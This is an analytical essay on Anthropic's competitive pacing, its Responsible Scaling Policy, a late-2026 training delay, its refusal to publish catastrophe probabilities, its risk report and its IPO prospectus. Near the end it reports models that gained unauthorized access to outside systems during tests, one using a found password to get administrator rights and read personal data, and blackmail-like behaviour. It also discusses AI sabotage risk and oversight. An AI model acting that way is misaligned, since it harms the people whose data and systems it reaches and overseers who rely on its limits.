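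Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as well as a race to the top. He thinks Anthropic could set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes that this would work to some extent, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he believes the leading company has more influence on the others.

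### The early Claude and Claude 3

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Anthropic had been holding back the first Claude for months. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter worried that the two companies were speeding up progress by competing. Another agreed but thought Anthropic deserved credit for giving up the investment and publicity that an early release would probably have brought.

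Someone else objected that news of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI's employees anyway. This commenter saw about a 30% chance that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. That is only a guess, but rivals can learn from an unreleased model, since knowing that something is possible often makes it much easier to build. The commenter who had praised Anthropic's restraint accepted the objection and ranked the options from best to worst by how much they speed up AI: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something that rivals hear about, demonstrating it in public, and releasing it amid publicity. Anthropic's conduct in 2022 falls somewhere in the middle of that scale.

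Some people came to believe that Anthropic would stay slightly behind its rivals. One commenter reported in 2023 that an employee had described the strategy as staying near the front to keep the research relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the model outperformed its competitors. Critics said the company's leaders had given investors and staff the impression that they wouldn't push the frontier. One argued that Anthropic had misled people about either the quality of Claude 3 or its own intentions.

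Anthropic did not promise in the 2023 essay to stay behind the frontier. It wrote only that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. The accusation that it broke such a promise therefore rests on what its leaders and employees said elsewhere, often in private, which is hard for outsiders to check. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* criticizes people for using "bad for race dynamics" to cover several different mechanisms. One common mechanism is that each better model gives rival companies a reason to pursue capabilities at the expense of safety. If so, releasing Claude 3 did more harm than training it, and the argument that safety research needs frontier models only requires training them.

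### The promise of commitments

The essay promises that Anthropic will soon make "externally legible commitments", meaning ones that outsiders can understand and check. The company would develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards, and it would let an independent organisation evaluate its models.

The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 put the first part into practice. It defined safety levels, modelled on those for biological laboratories, and committed Anthropic to pause training if its models became too capable for its precautions. Anthropic dropped this commitment to pause unilaterally when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It reasoned that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from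 what it recommends for the whole industry, and relies more on published risk reports.

Anthropic has done more to keep the promise of independent evaluation. Amodei reports that the evaluators he promised employee-like access have begun work. They can tell the public whether Anthropic follows its own rules but can't prevent it from changing those rules.

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic's leadership, charges that the company never specified what would make it halt. That is true of the 2023 essay, but the first version of the policy did state when training would have to pause. That rule concerned dangerous abilities and missing precautions. It didn't state what evidence would show that alignment is unsolvable, which is the reason the essay gave for never building very advanced AI.

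### The slowdown of late 2026

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable. He was worried about the Hugging Face attack and about AI advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because it was helping to build the next models. He proposed outside evaluators at every frontier company, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress within democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He added that slowing down "does not mean halting model training".

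On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it then had, and it wanted time to improve both, especially the protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and Lotz reports that Amodei was prepared to extend it. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

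Archimedes, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, suspected that the delay might involve no sacrifice. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that if Anthropic were pretending, somebody inside the company would probably expose it after such a public statement. RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is a sacrifice however the computers are used.

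In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) gives a model-based estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the company's other research continues. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait could have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over AI research. In that case, the group expects it to postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

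These estimates measure how much later dangerous systems will arrive, which is only part of what Anthropic wanted from the delay. Six weeks may be enough to better protect the next model's weights, even if its successors arrive almost as soon as before. But Lifland thinks making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement with China.

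The delay is narrower than the general halt that Anthropic described in 2023 for the near-pessimistic scenario. Anthropic postponed one stage of training for one model, while its other research and its competitors' research went on. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay is closer to the commitment in the original Responsible Scaling Policy to hold back a model until its precautions are ready, except that Anthropic chose to do so case by case. The paragraph announcing the delay gives no threshold by which outsiders could tell when the higher standard has been met.

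Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, "we would stop". This statement is plainer than anything in the essay, but it reverses the essay's burden of proof, because Anthropic would continue until it became convinced that it was in a pessimistic scenario.

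## Whether the missing probabilities matter

When Anthropic presented "Core Views on AI Safety" on LessWrong in March 2023, a reader asked how likely the company thought each scenario was, and on what evidence. Chris Olah replied that he wouldn't want to give an "official organizational probability distribution". His impression was that the staff's views averaged roughly to "a uniform prior over possibilities", meaning equal probability for each before considering the evidence, and that little evidence had changed their views since. He called a chance of about 33% for the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying".

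This was one co-founder's comment on a forum, and it isn't in the essay. Someone who read only the essay would learn that alignment might be impossible, but not that Olah thought his colleagues, on average, gave this about a one-in-three chance.

What counts as a uniform prior also depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and different divisions can lead to opposite decisions. Olah's 33% gives the three scenarios equal weight. But the intermediate scenario covers the widest range of difficulty, so a prior that is uniform along a scale of difficulty might give it 60% and the other two 20% each.

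### Reasons to withhold a number

Olah's main reason was that there was "no real empirical evidence", only plausible stories and intuitions that pointed in many directions. He also said views inside the company ranged from very pessimistic to optimistic. An official figure would have been an average that few employees believed, and outsiders would probably have mistaken it for an empirical finding.

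The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more generally in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. One way to get a probability is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with drivers, but nothing similar to an AI catastrophe has happened. Another is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but no such theory of AI exists. That leaves personal judgement, which they considered little better than a feeling written as a number. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on such questions either, since estimates of 1% and 10% are both consistent with the evidence until a catastrophe happens. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk levels.

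A survey of machine learning researchers shows how unstable these judgements are. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) cites 2022 results from the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI. A disaster of any kind can't be less likely than one with a particular cause, so the answers must have depended on the wording or on who got which question.

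These are good reasons to distrust the numbers, but they apply less well to a company than to a government. Narayanan and Kapoor worried about states using shaky estimates to restrict what other people do. Anthropic had to decide whether its own work was worth the risk, which required at least a rough view of the odds. If it withholds the number, it still makes that judgement, but others find it harder to examine. Anthropic also published a lower bound for the arrival of human-level AI, though that estimate rested largely on intuition too.

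### Reasons to publish one

A critic in the LessWrong discussion read Olah's uniform prior charitably as a sign that Anthropic took every viewpoint seriously, and uncharitably as leaving enough "wiggle room" to conclude that scaling was good whatever anyone argued, because the company could always appeal to a different possible world. For example, if someone says that scaling is reckless in a pessimistic world, Anthropic can point to the good that scaling does in an intermediate one. If Anthropic had published probabilities for these worlds, it would have to show that the good outweighs the harm.

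The critic was right about the logic, but that doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic reasoned this way. Olah's answer did put a burden on the company, because he also demanded very compelling evidence against the pessimistic scenario.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for AI safety, called in 2025 for companies to calculate the probability of losing control of superintelligence before they build it. He cited the example of Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, who said he had been willing to go ahead with the first nuclear test because the calculated odds of a runaway reaction were slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark said it wasn't enough for companies to feel good about their chances. He hoped that if several companies arrived at a figure together, governments would find the will to agree on safety rules.

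Tegmark and his students had tried a calculation of this kind. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker AI and a stronger one, and estimated how often the weaker one would win if it were rated 400 points lower on the scale used in chess. They put its chance of winning at about 52% in a debate, but only about 10% when it had to find a flaw hidden in computer code. The gap between those figures is a reason not to rely on either. Tegmark also had to assume that his games resembled the real task, whereas Compton's colleagues had a theory of nuclear reactions to work from. Still, a company that makes such a calculation has to write down its assumptions, and critics can then challenge them one at a time.

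### How the weights change the decision

Suppose Anthropic's work on frontier models makes no difference in optimistic scenarios, raises the chance of a good outcome by 5 percentage points in intermediate ones, and lowers it by 10 points in pessimistic ones. The overall effect is the average of these three effects, weighted by the probability of each scenario.

| Weights | Optimistic | Intermediate | Pessimistic | Overall effect |
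|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 33% | 33% | 33% | Loss of 1.7 points |
| Even spread along a scale of difficulty | 20% | 60% | 20% | Gain of 1 point |
| Pessimistic scenario unlikely | 30% | 60% | 10% | Gain of 2 points |

The work does more harm than good if the three scenarios are equally likely, but more good than harm if the intermediate scenario has a 60% probability and the pessimistic one 10%. The good and harm are equal when the intermediate scenario is exactly twice as likely as the pessimistic one. Olah's phrase is compatible with both the first and second rows, so a reader can't determine from it whether the work is worthwhile, even if everyone accepts the assumed effects.

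People dispute those effects as much as the weights. If the harm in pessimistic worlds were 4 points instead of 10, weighting the three scenarios equally would give a gain of 0.3 points. Whether frontier work would do harm in pessimistic worlds is also in doubt, since it might persuade the world to stop rather than mainly speed up the race.

Publishing the probabilities would therefore not have settled the argument. But Anthropic could have stated how probable the pessimistic scenario would have to become before it stopped building frontier models. That threshold would have been easier to defend, because a company can state one without claiming to know the present probability. Readers who disagree about the odds could then at least see what the company would do if their own estimates turned out to be right.

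### The numbers that filled the gap

Climate scientists had a similar argument in *Nature* in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected that policymakers need probabilities to judge how serious a risk is, and that if experts didn't supply them, users would make their own, less informed guesses. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, so the kind of probabilities used in natural science don't apply. Both sides had a point, but users did make their own guesses, as Schneider had warned. Many later studies treated a very high emissions scenario as "business as usual", and in 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather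 and Glen Peters explained in *Nature* that this was misleading. Grübler and Nakicenovic's reply applies only partly to AI. How fast companies build AI depends on their choices, but whether a given method can align a given system is mostly a technical question.

Readers of Anthropic's essay also had to find their numbers elsewhere, and the best-known one came from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives his estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity as 10% to 25%. But when Amodei gave that range in a 2023 podcast interview, he meant any catastrophe on the scale of human civilization, whether AI went wrong by itself or people misused it. In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is even vaguer. Neither figure is a probability for the pessimistic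 scenario, because misuse could cause a catastrophe even if alignment is easy, and governments could prevent anyone from building the dangerous systems even if alignment is impossible.

Evan Hubinger's figure is more precise, and it caused far more alarm. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives chose milder words in the press than in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Hubinger agreeing with Coxon and putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight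 team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

Hubinger's estimate is similar to the survey results, but it is a stronger claim because it covers only ten years, while the researchers in 2022 answered questions about AI's effects at any time in the future.

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Many people were shocked to learn that AI researchers discuss such odds at all, although Anthropic had been publishing warnings in words for more than three years. This suggests that the public can learn something from a number that it does not learn from "possible or even plausible", but a number can also mislead. Axios points out that a researcher may say 10% to express great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public may hear a measured failure rate,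 like that of an aircraft. Some people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and the company would have faced the same suspicion if it had published an official figure.

One outsider, a LessWrong commenter, guessed that Amodei and Jared Kaplan put the risk from misaligned AI at about a fifth of the commenter's own estimate, and the risk from totalitarian governments at about twice the commenter's estimate. The commenter also guessed that opinionated members of the alignment team were closer to the commenter's own view. In the same discussion, the commenter put the risk at around 40% if a company makes only a token effort on safety, with "very low confidence". If the comparison referred to that risk, the leaders' figure would be about 8%. This figure is a guess at other people's estimates, but unlike Amodei's public range, it covers only misalignment.

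Traders on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, have bet on which scenario Anthropic will endorse. At one point in April 2025, the small market *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* gave 56% to the intermediate scenario, 11% to the optimistic one and 4% to the pessimistic one. The remaining 29% was on Anthropic making no qualifying statement before 2030. To qualify, a statement must be official and express the equivalent of more than 80% confidence in one scenario. Employees' personal remarks do not count.

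Assuming Anthropic makes such a statement, these prices imply a 79% chance that it chooses the intermediate scenario and a 6% chance that it chooses the pessimistic one. These figures are the wrong weights for the example above because traders were predicting what Anthropic would announce, and a worried company might still wait a long time before endorsing a scenario that obliged it to stop.

### The risk reports

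Anthropic published a more systematic account of its risks in February 2026, in the first report under its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy. The executive summary of the *Risk Report* (2026) rates four kinds of catastrophic risk in words rather than numbers.

| Risk | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages the organization it works in | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up technology dangerously | Very low |
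| People use AI to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| People use AI to make new types of chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

These ratings are compatible with Hubinger's estimate, because Anthropic was rating the models it had at the time, chiefly Claude Opus 4.6, and Hubinger was thinking of systems that might exist within ten years. But Anthropic's summary doesn't define its ratings as probabilities, so one reader may take "very low" to mean one in twenty and another one in a million. The IPCC, which attaches likelihoods to many of its findings, defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%.

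A footnote on sabotage does give a percentage. Anthropic was giving priority to sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example a proportional increase of 50% or more. It didn't state the starting likelihood. A 50% increase would raise a likelihood of 2% to 3%, or one of 20% to 30%. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that its work so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test", which readers can't repeat without knowing the size of the harms.

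The report is more informative about the conditions that make sabotage likely. Anthropic considered serious harm very unlikely if models can't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely review their work. It considered such harm "highly plausible" if models routinely do major technical work with very little oversight, depending also on whether they have dangerous goals and how well people monitor them. By October, Anthropic was telling investors that its models wrote a large and growing share of its code and increasingly performed its research, including research on safety. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also warned that this work could outpace human reviewers. By Anthropic's own criteria, one of the conditions for serious sabotage was closer to being met. Stating conditions is useful even without a probability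 because readers can compare them with later events, but the 2023 essay did little of this.

### The prospectus

Anthropic made those disclosures to investors in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026 for its stock-market debut. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. Mills puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of the same section in Meta's filing.

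The most quoted sentence is more guarded than many headlines suggested. As ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports it, people inside and outside Anthropic had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers didn't build and run it with appropriate safeguards. The company reported this concern without saying how many of its people shared it or whether its leaders did. It also presented the danger as depending on missing safeguards, whereas in the essay's pessimistic scenario no safeguard would be enough. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) makes a similar point about the sentence's conditions, which people who cite the sentence as a confession tend to leave out.

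The sentence contains no probability. Mills, Nolan, Ortutay and ABC News all picked out the filing's most striking warnings, but none reports that the filing gives a probability of catastrophe. Nolan had to take Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% from Amodei's earlier remarks.

American securities law doesn't require companies to give probabilities for the risks they disclose. The rule on risk factors, reprinted in the National Law Review, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky". In 2016 the Securities and Exchange Commission considered making companies discuss the probability of each risk too, according to the law firm Davis Polk, which expected the idea to make some of them "shudder".

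The law does change the legal consequences of leaving out a fact. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, people who buy shares can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares if the filing contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted one that investors needed to avoid being misled. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company has no such defence. Nobody could have sued under this provision over the 2023 essay, because it wasn't part of an offer of shares.

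The effect is visible in what Anthropic disclosed about past events. Mills reports that Anthropic told investors about four models that had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model had used a password it found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also acknowledged that its models had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and that its safeguards were incomplete. A court could check these facts, and a company that hid them would run a serious legal risk.

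A probability of catastrophe would be an opinion, which the law treats differently from a statement of fact. The US Supreme Court held in the 2015 *Omnicare* case that a sincere opinion in such a filing isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it misleads investors by omitting facts about the basis for its opinion. Anthropic could therefore have published an honest estimate, but it would have had to defend its reasoning, and lawyers could have compared the figure with what senior employees said in private. A long list of things that "could" happen is legally much safer, but it presents extinction in the same way as the loss of key staff and doesn't show how likely either is.

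Public estimates of the risk, including Amodei's, didn't stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares, which closed their first day 17% above the offer price. Buyers may still have believed him, because a disaster that killed everyone would make all other investments worthless too, and an investor would gain nothing by avoiding Anthropic's shares. Under the liability law, only people who bought the shares can sue, and damages can't exceed the offer price. Everyone else bears the same risk of catastrophe but has no such right to the facts.
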